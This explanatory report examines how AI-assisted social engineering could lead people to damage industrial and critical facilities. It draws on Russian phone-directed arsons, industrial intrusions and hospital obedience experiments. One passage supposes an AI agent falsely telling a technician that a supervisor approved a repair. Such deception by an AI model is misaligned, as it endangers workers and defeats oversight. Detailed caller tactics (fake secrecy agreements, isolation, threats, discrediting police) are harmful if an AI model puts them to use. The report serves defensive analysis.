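# AI-enabled social engineering and physical harm: deceiving people into damaging industrial and critical facilities

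## How deceiving a person can lead to physical damage

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into doing something that serves an attacker. Most people know it from fraud, such as when a clerk pays a false invoice or an employee types a password into a fake login page. Attackers can use the same methods on people who run power grids, waterworks and chemical plants, where a successful deception can cause a blackout, wrecked machinery or injuries. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now write the messages, imitate the voices and carry on the conversations that this kind of deception needs.

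A pretext is the false story and identity an attacker uses to make a request. Phishing is sending deceptive messages to many people. Spear phishing is sending a deceptive message written for one chosen person, and vishing is deception by telephone or voice message. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person.

### Plants, operators and safety systems

Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as distinct from the office systems that handle email and accounts. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), describes a typical installation as a set of control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures something physical, such as pressure or temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, which an actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor)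 carries out. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), partly to take account of changed threats, but a revision won't change how control loops work.

Operators run or supervise the equipment, in a control room or on site. Control-room operators know the process mainly through a screen that shows readings and accepts commands. This makes automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, a hazard even without an attack.

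Stopping an industrial process to check for a problem is also expensive. An office can restart a computer that behaves suspiciously, but many industrial processes run continuously, and NIST notes that their owners have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. The equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five years for office computers, so much of it lacks features such as encryption and password protection.

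Industrial facilities back up the operator with protections that do not depend on anyone's judgement. An interlock prevents an action while conditions are unsafe, no matter who orders it. A safety instrumented system uses its own sensors and controls to bring a process to a safe state when the process crosses a set limit. Designers traditionally kept these systems physically and logically separate from ordinary controls, so that a failure in one would leave the other working. Some newer products let the two communicate, but they must still meet the same safety standard.

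*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes two safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An access system interlocks entry to the tunnel with the state of the accelerator, and a detector safety system can override routine control when it registers a hazardous condition. The paper also distinguishes protecting people from protecting equipment. Engineers build these protections for different purposes, so a system that protects a magnet will not necessarily protect a technician beside it.

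### Three routes from a lie to damage

In the best-documented route, a deceived employee gives an attacker access to machines, and the attacker does the damage. The 2015 attack on Ukrainian grid companies, for example, began with spear-phishing emails that tricked employees into downloading malicious attachments, according to *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2025). *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Krause, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) describes how the intruders then moved from the office network to the network that controls the grid, operated switches in several substations and cut off power to 225,000 customers. After deceiving the employees, the attackers still had to do all the technical work themselves.

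Attackers can deceive people without sending them a message. Krause and colleagues recount how the group behind the Dragonfly malware broke into three makers of industrial control equipment and planted its code in software on the makers' websites, where a careful engineer would expect to find genuine software. Infected USB drives are another way in, and they can reach machines that have no network connection. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the usual example, though how it got there is less certain than many retellings suggest. Krause and colleagues call USB drives a suspected route, and *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure* leaves open whether someone planted them or employees carried them in unknowingly.

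Alternatively, the deceived person carries out the damaging act, as people in Russia did when telephone fraudsters talked them into arson. At a plant, this person may already have the keys and passwords, so the attacker needs no malware, and systems designed to detect intruders register only an authorised employee at work. Krause and colleagues rate insider attacks as low in difficulty and high in impact for this reason, though they have disgruntled employees in mind. Deception would give an outsider some of an insider's access, but unlike a saboteur, a deceived operator doesn't want the damage, still has training and doubts, and will normally stop on noticing what is happening.

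Krause and colleagues describe how forged sensor data could lead control-room staff to correct a problem that does not exist, or to overload a line that their screens show as normal. Deception can also cause damage by keeping people from acting. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes how, during the Stuxnet attack, the operators' screens showed a stable process while the centrifuges were tearing themselves apart. The operators therefore had no reason to intervene.

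The last route is to deceive many people outside a facility into changing their behaviour at once, so that they overload it. The physical basis is clearest for electricity, where generation and consumption must match at every moment to hold the grid's frequency at 50 or 60 hertz. Krause and colleagues put Europe's fastest reserve at 3 gigawatts, about the output of two large power stations, with slower reserves taking over after 5 and 15 minutes. If the frequency still drifts by a full hertz, grid companies have to disconnect customers or turn power stations down. However, the attackers in their scenario control hijacked devices, such as solar installations, which can all switch in the same second. People read a message at different times, and many ignore it, so the physics of the grid is not enough to establish whether a crowd could act together fast enough.

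### A person with an AI tool, and an AI agent that deceives

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or telephone. Agents can do much of an attacker's work. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the AI company Anthropic into an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. Even with that much automation, people were behind the campaign and wanted the break-ins.

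An AI agent can also deceive a worker without anyone asking it to. For example, an agent assigned to book a repair before Friday might find that a technician will not proceed without a supervisor's approval, and falsely say that the supervisor has approved. If the repair then goes wrong, there is no attacker behind the deception. The threat of punishment therefore does little good, and the people who build and supervise the agent have to fix the problem.

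*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) divides AI risks to infrastructure into malicious use and vulnerabilities or failures of AI systems. An AI agent that lies to a technician is closer to the second category but doesn't fit it well, because the paper covers systems that infrastructure companies have themselves adopted, and the technician's company may never have adopted the agent. Malicious use and an AI failure would look the same to the technician, and a call to the supervisor on a known number would expose the lie in either case.

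### Why people comply, and what AI could change

Social engineering relies on old techniques. Authority makes a request seem like an order from someone entitled to give it. Urgency leaves a person no time for second thoughts, and isolation keeps them from sharing their doubts with a colleague. A request that seems routine gives them no reason to think about it at all. False readings change the evidence, so even a careful person can reason correctly and reach a wrong conclusion.

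Several features of industrial work make deception easier. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, points out that plants rely on specialist roles, outside vendors, maintenance windows and urgent operational language, so a deceptive message can look like part of the job. NIST notes that a single vendor sometimes provides all the support for a piece of equipment, which makes messages that seem to come from that vendor more credible. NIST also advises designing plants to step down from full automation to manual operation when things go wrong. This is sound engineering, but it means that plants depend most on individual people during an emergency, whether real or invented.

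AI could change social engineering in four ways. First, it could reduce the effort each attempt takes. Ghanem writes that reconnaissance which took weeks now takes an afternoon, though this describes a trend and is not a measured result. Second, AI could fit messages more closely to their targets. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that language models can infer personal attributes from someone's public posts and support personalised deception on a large scale. In a plant, the details that make a message convincing may be professional ones, such as a plausible maintenance task. Third, AI could imitate a known voice, which criminals already do in fraud, according to police agencies cited by Jackson and colleagues. Fourth, it could hold a live conversation, answering awkward questions and adjusting its story in ways a fixed email cannot.

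None of this amounts to a new kind of attack. Crichton and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with people from government, industry and five infrastructure sectors, concluded in 2024 that AI lowers the barrier to entry but does not necessarily present a novel threat by itself. Ghanem holds much the same view two years later. Jackson and colleagues caution that industry reports may overstate threats such as phishing to drive demand for products. An old attack can still do more harm when AI makes it easier to carry out, but how much more depends on what has to happen after the message arrives.

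### The chain of conditions

Five things must happen in sequence for a deceived person to cause damage directly. The figures beside them are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

- The attempt reaches the person: 0.5.
- The person believes it: 0.3.
- The person, believing it, acts: 0.2.
- The act passes other people's checks: 0.1.
- The physical protections fail: 0.05.

Believing a caller and acting on the request are separate steps, because someone may accept that the plant manager is on the line and still refuse, or ask for the order in writing. Experimenters often measure several steps together as a compliance rate, the share of people who receive a request and do what it asks. Checks by other people include out-of-band verification, confirming a request through a second channel that the requester did not supply, and the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to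 take part in a critical action.

The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00015

If n attempts are independent and each has chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about one in 6,700, 1,000 attempts give about a 14% chance of at least one success, so a remote possibility per attempt becomes a serious one when an attacker can easily make many attempts.

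If a voice clone doubles the chance of belief from 0.3 to 0.6, the figure for 1,000 attempts rises to about 26%. If the plant then makes checks by others ten times stricter, so that one bad act in a hundred gets past them instead of one in ten, the figure falls to about 3%. That is well below where it started, even though the checks don't make anyone harder to fool. A voice clone makes people more likely to believe the attacker, and live conversation also makes them more likely to act, but neither directly affects an interlock.

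Ghanem simulated an attack on an illustrative factory with 120 employees. A message about maintenance tricked an engineer into giving up credentials, and the attacker then tried to reach the machinery. Over 1,000 episodes, the attacker reached the physical process in 24.7% with fixed defences and in 3.3% with defences that tightened as suspicious signs accumulated. These percentages depend on the simulator's assumptions and are not rates for real plants, but they show how much defences can change the outcome after the deception has worked.

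Analysts of cyber attacks estimate risk in a similar way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that the steps succeed and the damage from a success. In seven of its nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk, and no single factor was responsible for the increase. The study's experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed one. By that measure, the 1,000 is the least certain figure in the worked example. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

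The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, but they affect one another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one attempt in twenty is reported to the security staff, and that a report stops the campaign. The attacker then gets about twenty attempts on average instead of 1,000, and the chance of any success drops from 14% to about 0.3%. A working telephone number for reporting odd requests might help more than extensive training in how to spot them.

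When many sites share a weakness, the average loss stays the same but is concentrated in rarer, larger losses. If the 0.05 for physical protections represents a design fault that is present either at every site or at none, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts falls to about 5%. But if the fault exists, the attacker can expect about three successes. An attacker who finds that a method works at one site also has good reason to try it at others.

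The steps within a single attempt also depend on one another. Multiplying their probabilities is exact if each figure assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, but gives the wrong answer if the steps are measured separately. For example, a second operator looking at the same falsified screen is a poor check on the first. If that raises the chance of passing the check from 0.1 to 0.8, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts rises from 14% to about 70%. Jackson and colleagues therefore propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which a change in one alters the probabilities of others.

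In layers of protection analysis, safety engineers estimate how often a triggering event occurs and combine that frequency with the probability that every layer of protection fails at the same time. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) extends the method to cyber attacks by calculating the probability that the ordinary control system and the safety instrumented system both fail, since an attacker may be able to reach both. If the two systems share a connection, multiplying their separate failure probabilities can make a plant look much safer than it is.

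## Recorded cases of people deceived into causing damage

Callers posing as officials have talked people in Russia into setting fire to military enlistment offices, banks and police cars. These arsons are the largest documented set of cases in which deceived people did the damage themselves. The independent Russian outlet Mediazona counted 187 of them between the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and January 2025, compared with 93 attacks by opponents of the war (*The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer*, 2025). It drew the arson cases from media reports, police statements and court records.

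| Year | Attacks directed by telephone | Attacks in protest against the war |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 1 |

Mediazona found other motives for another 105 attacks, or could not establish one, so the number of deceived arsonists may be higher. These cases are easy to misread. Meduza's *Arson by proxy* describes the first known one, in which a 65-year-old Moscow woman set fire to a military official's car in August 2022 and shouted pro-Ukrainian slogans during her arrest. Anti-war channels on the messaging app Telegram celebrated her as a protester. Her relatives then explained that she supported the war and that strangers on the telephone had talked her into it.

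The telephone-directed fires came in bursts. At least 37 occurred from 29 July to 3 August 2023, and 65 more from 13 to 27 December 2024, so three weeks account for more than half of the total. The timing more likely reflects decisions by the callers than a change in how easily Russians could be deceived. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to how many fires the same callers could cause with a sustained effort. Russia's Interior Ministry counted 55 crimes between 18 and 26 December, including attempted bombings (The Moscow Times, 2024). That is close to Mediazona's figure, though the two counts probably share many of the same police reports.

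Mediazona separately counted at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the presidential election of March 2024. People poured dye into ballot boxes, set fire to voting booths and let off fireworks, often in front of witnesses and cameras. There were at least 25 prosecutions for obstructing an election that year, compared with at least 54 in the previous 15 years combined. Mediazona links all 25 to telephone callers, but one of the verdicts says a woman acted because she was promised 30,000 roubles and does not mention any deception.

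Mediazona's total ends in January 2025, and later figures measure other things. Political Prisoners Memorial's *Political Repression and Political Prisoners in Russia in 2025* (2026) lists 318 people charged with acts of terrorism in politically motivated prosecutions that began in 2025, and forecasts that the number will reach 803 as more cases come to light. The figure includes protesters, paid arsonists and others as well as deceived people. The organisation warns that it is often hard to tell whether the accused worked with Ukrainian services, whether they did so knowingly, or whether Russian services entrapped them or fabricated evidence.

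### From theft to arson

The deception usually had two stages. Callers first convinced people that thieves were after their savings and persuaded them to move the money to a "safe" account, which the callers controlled. Someone posing as an officer then asked the victim to start a fire as part of a secret operation that would supposedly catch the thieves and recover the money.

In August 2023, Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old from St Petersburg, borrowed 200,000 roubles (about $2,000) and lost it all to phone scammers. The callers then told her that a fire at an enlistment office would expose the culprits. They promised her a reward from the state and threatened her with a debt of a million roubles if she refused. At the office door she grew nervous and dropped the bottle. She lit the spilled liquid and went home expecting thanks. When police officers knocked at two in the morning, she did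 not realise they had come about a crime. A military court sentenced her to ten years in prison.

Most victims break off contact after the theft, according to Mediazona. Those who stay in contact have already lost a lot of money by following a stranger's instructions, so they have a strong reason to hope that the stranger is genuine. The number of them who agreed to start a fire, even if it were known, would be a poor guide to how an employee would respond to a first call at work. At least one person set a fire without having lost any money. Tuaita Shamsudinova, a single mother in Tver, applied for a loan on the callers' instructions, but the bank rejected her application. She still set a fire because she believed it would clear her loans, although she had none.

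Nobody knows how many people refused callers' requests to commit arson, because people who hang up rarely appear in court files or newspapers. The journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), cite an estimate by the security company Kaspersky Lab that telephone scammers approached every second Russian in 2025. Most of those callers only wanted money, so the estimate can't be used to calculate what share of people asked to commit arson did so. One refusal became public after an 18-year-old student in Moscow died by suicide in December 2024. His mother said that unknown people had been calling and messaging him all day and that he had refused to carry out an attack for them.

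### What the court verdicts contain

Mediazona analysed 45 published arson verdicts, 24 of which recount the defendant's testimony in detail. The callers claimed to be bank or tax officials, police officers or officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and sent forged identity cards and paperwork as proof. Eduard Ovcharenko, a 52-year-old sailor, had doubts but agreed after he received a photograph of an order appointing him to a special task. The photograph came from the same people who told him the story. Out-of-band verification addresses this weakness by checking a claim through a separate channel.

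Many defendants said the callers had forbidden them to discuss the matter with anyone. Some signed fake secrecy agreements that threatened prosecution for any breach. The callers stayed on the line until the fire was burning, and often had the person position the phone so they could watch.

This work was laborious and usually shared among several callers. According to one ruling, an 82-year-old woman in Perm spoke with them at least 155 times in nine days, about 17 times a day. The callers all appear to have been human. AI might take over much of their work, but the Russian cases don't show whether it would persuade people as well.

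People who recognised the deception could not always stop the person being deceived. Elena Degtereva, a cleaner in Komsomolsk-on-Amur, made petrol bombs in front of her son. He told her that the callers were fraudsters and stood in her way, but she pushed him aside. In Vladimir, a clerk named Zhanna Romanovskaya told her boss that she was working with the FSB and had signed a non-disclosure agreement. He realised she was being deceived and told her so, but she did not believe him. Both men were right but could do little more than argue, whereas a two-person rule would have let them block the action.

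The callers also discredited the officers who were most likely to expose the deception. They told the woman in the first Moscow case that the officers who came for her would be bandits. A 67-year-old woman in Nizhny Tagil took another call while she was being arrested, and the caller told her that the police in front of her were fake.

People who hesitated were threatened. Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, was not convinced by the story about the enlistment office and refused. The supposed FSB officer then told him that his family would face trouble. Vaitzel later stood trial for arson, so his refusal did not last. Anyone who resisted the same threats would probably not appear in the court records.

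None of the convicted people in Mediazona's sample had a clear anti-war position, and character references often described them as patriots. Soldatov and Borogan think fear explains much of the obedience. They think people who have lived for decades under powerful security services feel too defenceless to question instructions from someone claiming to be an FSB officer. This may well explain why these schemes took hold in Russia in particular and, if so, the Russian numbers are a poor guide to what would happen in other countries.

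### How far to trust the defendants

Someone caught burning a building has an obvious reason to blame a caller. A protester in Russia has a stronger reason than most, because courts there have imprisoned anti-war attackers more often than people directed by phone. Of the 56 phone-directed cases whose outcomes Mediazona could establish, 30 ended in suspended sentences and 13 in prison terms. Courts imprisoned the attackers in 54 of 66 anti-war cases.

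A claim of deception was no defence. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles major crimes, warned that accomplices are criminally liable even if they were coerced. In all 45 verdicts the judges treated the arson as deliberate. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years for military recruitment office arson* describes the case of Galina Ivanova, aged 76, who had received hundreds of calls in a month and lost up to 500,000 roubles. Investigators opened a separate case over the fraud against her, but she was still sentenced to ten years for a terrorist attack.

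Much of the evidence supporting the defendants' claims that they were deceived comes from other people. Relatives and colleagues testified to conversations before the fires. One caller stayed on the line after an arrest and threatened the real police officers. In 26 of the 45 rulings, the judges wrote that unidentified people had deceived the defendant, and in 11 rulings they found both deception and collusion.

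However, the verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem from these numbers. In 39 cases the defendant confessed in full, and 17 defendants accepted a procedure in which the court does not examine the evidence. In those cases the judge's description of the deception may repeat the case file. Five verdicts did not mention callers, so Mediazona established their role from press reports.

Some of the arsonists may also have acted for payment. The Moscow Times' *Wave of Attempted Arson Attacks Hits Russia* reported that, during the December 2024 wave, the state news agency TASS cited an unnamed law enforcement source who said fraudsters had offered people money for the attacks. Whether an arsonist was trying to recover stolen savings or earn a fee matters a good deal in judging whether they were deceived, but a short police statement can easily leave this unclear.

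*AI made me do it*, a report on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net, describes a man in Ukraine's Sumy region who burned two vehicles belonging to soldiers and said that prompts from an artificial intelligence had encouraged him. The court disregarded this explanation. Investigators had found that a stranger online paid him $500 per vehicle and that he filmed the fires as proof.

### How much damage the fires did

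Most of the attempts with known results did little harm. Meduza reported no damage in most of the first 16 cases, through April 2023. Eleven of the 16 people were over 55, and several others were vulnerable, including a man with a disability and a mother who had brought her newborn baby. A court in Yekaterinburg later sentenced a 50-year-old man to 14 years for a fire that caused 2,700 roubles (roughly $30) in damage, according to The New Times' *50-year-old Yekaterinburg resident sentenced to 14 years in prison* (2025).

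Criminal sentences like that one do not measure harm. Mediazona found 28 people whom investigators had charged with terrorism for essentially the same acts that brought others suspended sentences. Ten of the 28 cases came from one FSB jurisdiction, St Petersburg and the surrounding region, so location may have mattered more than the size of the fire.

A few attacks were more serious. Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* describes a December 2024 explosion at a bank branch in St Petersburg that wrecked cash machines and blew out windows but injured no one. Surveillance footage showed an elderly woman pouring liquid on the machines and filming as she set them alight.

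The damage was modest in large part because most of these people did not know the buildings they attacked, had no relevant skill, and carried a bottle of petrol or solvent. They or their callers also chose targets that any passer-by could reach. The arsons are therefore a poor guide to how much damage a deceived operator could do.

One case involves a person with inside access. A military court of Russia's Northern Fleet sentenced a 20-year-old contract soldier to 15 years for burning military equipment on the instructions of fraudsters, according to an April 2026 Moscow Times report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The fraudsters had first contacted him in May 2025. He followed their instructions despite being under military discipline, in an organisation at war that had good reason to warn its members about such calls. A single conviction cannot show how many other soldiers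 ignored similar calls.

Deceived people can also endanger themselves and their neighbours. In June 2026 a woman in Chelyabinsk set fire to her flat under the influence of fraudsters, the state agency RIA Novosti reported in *В Челябинске женщина под влиянием мошенников подожгла свою квартиру* (2026). The Polish site Telepolis.pl, in *Oddała oszustom oszczędności i podpaliła dom. Bo kazali*, adds that the callers promised her an insurance payout and supervised her by video. As smoke filled the flat, the man on the call told her she was in no danger and should stay, but she fled. Firefighters evacuated ten people and nobody was hurt. Investigators began checking whether the case amounted to attempted murder.

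A case in Volgodonsk, in southern Russia, could have caused far more harm. Callers posing as FSB officers recruited a 16-year-old girl there, apparently in December 2025. Soldatov and Borogan write that she believed she was taking a rucksack of money to a corrupt official at the city hall. The rucksack held a bomb equivalent to 10 kilograms of TNT, enough to destroy part of the building and almost certainly kill her.

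The arsonists knew that they were starting a fire, and some of them balked. The girl had no such reason to hesitate, because carrying a bag seems harmless. A policeman stopped her because the rucksack was large. He didn't need to judge whether her story was true, and neither does anyone who checks the object or the action instead of the explanation.

### Who made the calls

Russian officials blame Ukraine. The FSB has said that most of the callers operate from there, and the Prosecutor General's Office has claimed that organisations connected with the government in Kyiv finance them. A deputy head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said that the callers pass about 40% of what they steal to the Ukrainian armed forces. Both claims about the money could be true, but they come from officials on one side of a war, and Mediazona did not find evidence that settles the matter.

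There is independent evidence of fraudulent call centres in Ukraine. In 2020, before the full-scale invasion, the Organised Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, described a centre in Kyiv that defrauded people around the world. In 2023, researchers at the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime found that such centres had begun to use patriotic appeals in their job advertisements. The researchers also concluded that the stolen money went offshore or into cryptocurrency and did not benefit the Ukrainian economy.

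None of that establishes who decided to add arson to the business. Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the calls. During the first big wave, The Moscow Times (2023) noted that it was unclear who the callers were or whether they had any link to Ukraine. The courts have not settled either question since. In 27 of the 45 verdicts, investigators had moved the case against the unidentified callers into separate proceedings, and the Russian authorities have been unable to catch the callers.

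The motive is equally unclear. Arson takes up a caller's time and brings in no money, which suggests a political purpose, as do the slogans that some victims shouted. But one caller reportedly laughed while his victim set off fireworks in a bank and a supermarket, and another, when Shamsudinova confronted him, cheerfully told her that he was a scammer and that the police were already looking for her. Some of the callers may have enjoyed the cruelty. The motive affects the risk to industry because a state service, unlike a fraud business, would have reasons to steer people toward railways and power equipment.

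### Recruits who do not know the purpose

Young people who take paid jobs from strangers online are a different group, and they already target railway equipment often. Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026) counted at least 240 people under 18 whom Russian authorities had detained over sabotage or terrorist attacks since the start of the war. Investigators attributed 205 of these cases to financial motives, six to the influence of scammers and five to opposition to the war. The motives in the remaining 24 are unclear.

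These teenagers knew they were damaging property for pay, but their clients deceived them about the reason and the risk. The clients usually presented the job as part of an insurance fraud, played down the danger, and never mentioned that Russian law treats such fires as terrorism or sabotage. Most targets were relay cabinets, the trackside boxes that hold railway signalling equipment. Others were mobile phone masts, transformers and military aircraft.

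Small jobs sometimes led to bigger ones. In December 2022 an 18-year-old in Mordovia received an offer to start a fire on a railway line. He was afraid of being cheated, so he passed the job on to a 16-year-old acquaintance in Siberia, who recruited 11 more people. The group set 17 fires between Moscow and Krasnoyarsk, and police uncovered it when two members travelled to the far east of Russia to burn fighter jets. The client had offered 20,000 roubles for a relay cabinet and $800,000 for a jet. The recruits thus passed a lie on to people the client had never approached.

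The physical results were worse than in the telephone cases. In August 2024 two boys, aged 15 and 16, burned the cab of an electric locomotive in the Vologda region, and an explosion threw one of them onto the tracks. Other teenagers destroyed or damaged military aircraft, and Ukrainian military intelligence published videos of some of the fires.

These cases are less clear as evidence about deception, because a teenager who accepts cash for arson needs a less convincing story, and some may have guessed the truth. Russian services also ran their own operations. In March 2026, a regional branch of the FSB said that in what it called a social experiment, it had taken three hours to find ten people willing to do any job for money, including sabotage. The branch did not publish how many people saw the offer, so even this deliberate test gives no compliance rate.

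Russia appears to recruit in Ukraine in a similar way. The Security Service of Ukraine's *Following SSU investigation, another arsonist who acted on russia's behalf sentenced* describes an unemployed man who was looking for easy money on Telegram and set fire to a signal box on a Ukrainian railway line. The agency does not claim that anyone misled him about the purpose of the fire, so he probably counts as a paid saboteur.

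Larger operations have used people who knew nothing about the plan. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian military airfields with drones hidden in trucks. Political Prisoners Memorial covers that operation in a chapter on the prosecution of people who unwittingly helped carry out major acts of sabotage. As in Volgodonsk, someone who moves a sealed load is not asked to do anything damaging that they could refuse.

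### False orders to people at work

Some older cases are closer to an operator's situation because the deceived people were on duty and responsible for safety. In April 2016, a caller claiming to be from the fire department told staff at a Burger King in Coon Rapids, Minnesota, that the building might explode and that they had to break its windows. Police arrived to find them smashing the glass. Similar calls caused damage at restaurants in other US states that year.

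These hoaxes suggest that this kind of obedience is not peculiar to Russia. They also required no prior theft or weeks of conversation. The staff believed they were preventing a disaster, so the caller could exploit their sense of responsibility. It is easier to imagine a caller making that kind of request to plant staff than asking them to commit arson. But breaking a window is a minor precaution if the danger might be real, and the restaurant employees were not trained to judge a gas hazard. Restaurants that ignored such a call are unlikely to have made the news.

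Trained professionals have followed false instructions too. In 2016 someone broadcast unauthorised messages on aviation frequencies near Melbourne, and the crew of a Virgin Australia airliner abandoned a landing because of a false instruction. The aircraft later landed safely. Police charged a 19-year-old man.

The pilots followed their training, which requires crews to obey a controller's order to break off an approach, a routine manoeuvre that keeps an aircraft away from danger on the runway. They had little reason to resist the false order because it appeared to come from a controller and fit normal procedure, but the action it called for was safe. The incident is good evidence that a professional can act on a stranger's voice, but much weaker evidence that the same crew would have obeyed an order that put the aircraft at risk, since they could then have checked it against their instruments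 and their own judgement.

### Industrial cases in which deception gave access

In the well-known industrial cases, the attackers caused the damage themselves, rather than the employees they deceived. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reported in 2014 that attackers had used spear phishing and other social engineering to enter the office network of a steel mill. They moved from there into the production network, where control components began to fail. The operators could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage.

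The BSI wrote that the attackers knew a good deal about both industrial controls and office computers. Its account is only a few sentences long and does not name the mill, so outsiders cannot check how much the deception contributed. They also cannot tell whether the attackers damaged the furnace deliberately or by accident while exploring a system they only partly understood.

Much more is publicly known about the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015, which also began with spear phishing. Employees opened the emailed attachments months before the power went out, and the intruders used that time to study the networks and collect passwords. They then opened circuit breakers through the grid companies' own remote access. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens while locked out of the controls.

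The operators could see that something was wrong and tried to stop it, so they were not deceived at the moment of the damage. Afterwards, crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took a few hours. The recovery depended on equipment that people could still operate manually and on staff who knew how to do it.

Intruders attacked Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, in August 2023. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, Clorox alleged that the intruders had telephoned a help desk run by its contractor Cognizant, and that staff there had reset passwords without verifying the caller's identity. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant rejected the claim, saying that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services and that it was not responsible for Clorox's cybersecurity.

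If the allegation is true, the deceived employee performed a routine help-desk service. The intruders and Clorox's response to them caused everything that followed. Clorox took systems offline, returned to processing orders by hand and ran short of products. Public accounts describe lost production and sales but no broken machinery or injuries, so the case is better classed as costly disruption than as physical damage.

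## Experiments on staff who receive false orders or false readings

Researchers running an experiment place every call themselves, so they can count refusals and calculate a compliance rate, which the recorded cases don't allow. The best-known such experiment took place in an American hospital in the 1960s. The situation was fairly close to a plant operator's, because a trained person on duty took a call from a stranger who claimed authority and asked them to do something dangerous.

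### A telephoned overdose

Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The caller, whom none of the nurses had met, said he was a doctor from the psychiatry department. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten in the medicine cabinet and give a patient 20 milligrams, twice the 10-milligram daily maximum on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was a placebo, and a hidden observer stepped in before any patient received it.

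Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set off to give the drug, though each had four good reasons to refuse: she did not know the caller, hospital rules forbade giving medicine on a telephone order, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was double the limit on the box. She needed no special expertise to notice any of this. Only one nurse asked who the doctor was and why he was on the ward.

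The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. About half of the 21 said they had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest said they had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. In a plant, a clearer label or a louder alarm might help someone who overlooked a limit, but not someone who saw it and trusted the caller's judgement over it. The proportions are uncertain because a nurse who had just learned what she had nearly done might prefer to say she had overlooked the label. The science-video publisher JoVE reports that the nurses felt embarrassment, mild anxiety and guilt afterwards.

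The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed with anyone who refused. Staff were used to breaking the rule against telephone orders, so another such order did not seem suspicious. How well the result applies to a plant depends a good deal on local habits. A false request by phone would look normal where supervisors regularly phone in requests and complete the paperwork later, but it would stand out at a site where nobody does this.

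At another hospital, the researchers described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses and asked what they would do. All the students and ten of the graduates said they would refuse. These answers differ sharply from what the telephoned nurses did, but the comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different people, most of those questioned were still students, and they had no impatient doctor on the line. According to JoVE, several of the investigators had not expected many nurses to comply.

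People also underestimate obedience in other settings. In Stanley Milgram's laboratory experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 65% went to the maximum in the version he published in 1963. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study in which 414 adults read about that experiment and predicted much less obedience than Milgram had found. Telling half of them the true figure did not significantly change what they predicted about themselves. So a plant manager will learn little from operators' confident assurances that they would not fall for a false order.

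### Why a later study found the opposite

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) changed three conditions of an earlier experiment and telephoned 18 hospital nurses to order an overdose of Valium. Only two of the nurses prepared to give it.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor none of the nurses had met | The name of a real doctor the nurses knew |
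| Drug | Unfamiliar and not on the ward's stock list | Valium, which the nurses knew well |
| Colleagues | Probably nobody at hand to ask | Free to consult others |
| Nurses ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Both studies are small, but chance does not explain a gap this wide. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well, is about 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's nurses and about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's.

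Familiarity with the drug is a plausible cause of the drop in compliance. A nurse who has given Valium many times knows from experience that the dose is wrong and what it could do to the patient. A nurse asked to give Astroten had only the label and a doctor who seemed to know better. The chance to talk to a colleague is an equally plausible cause, since a doubt is easier to act on once someone else shares it. JoVE attributes the drop to this chance, but the experiment cannot support that, because the drug and the caller also changed.

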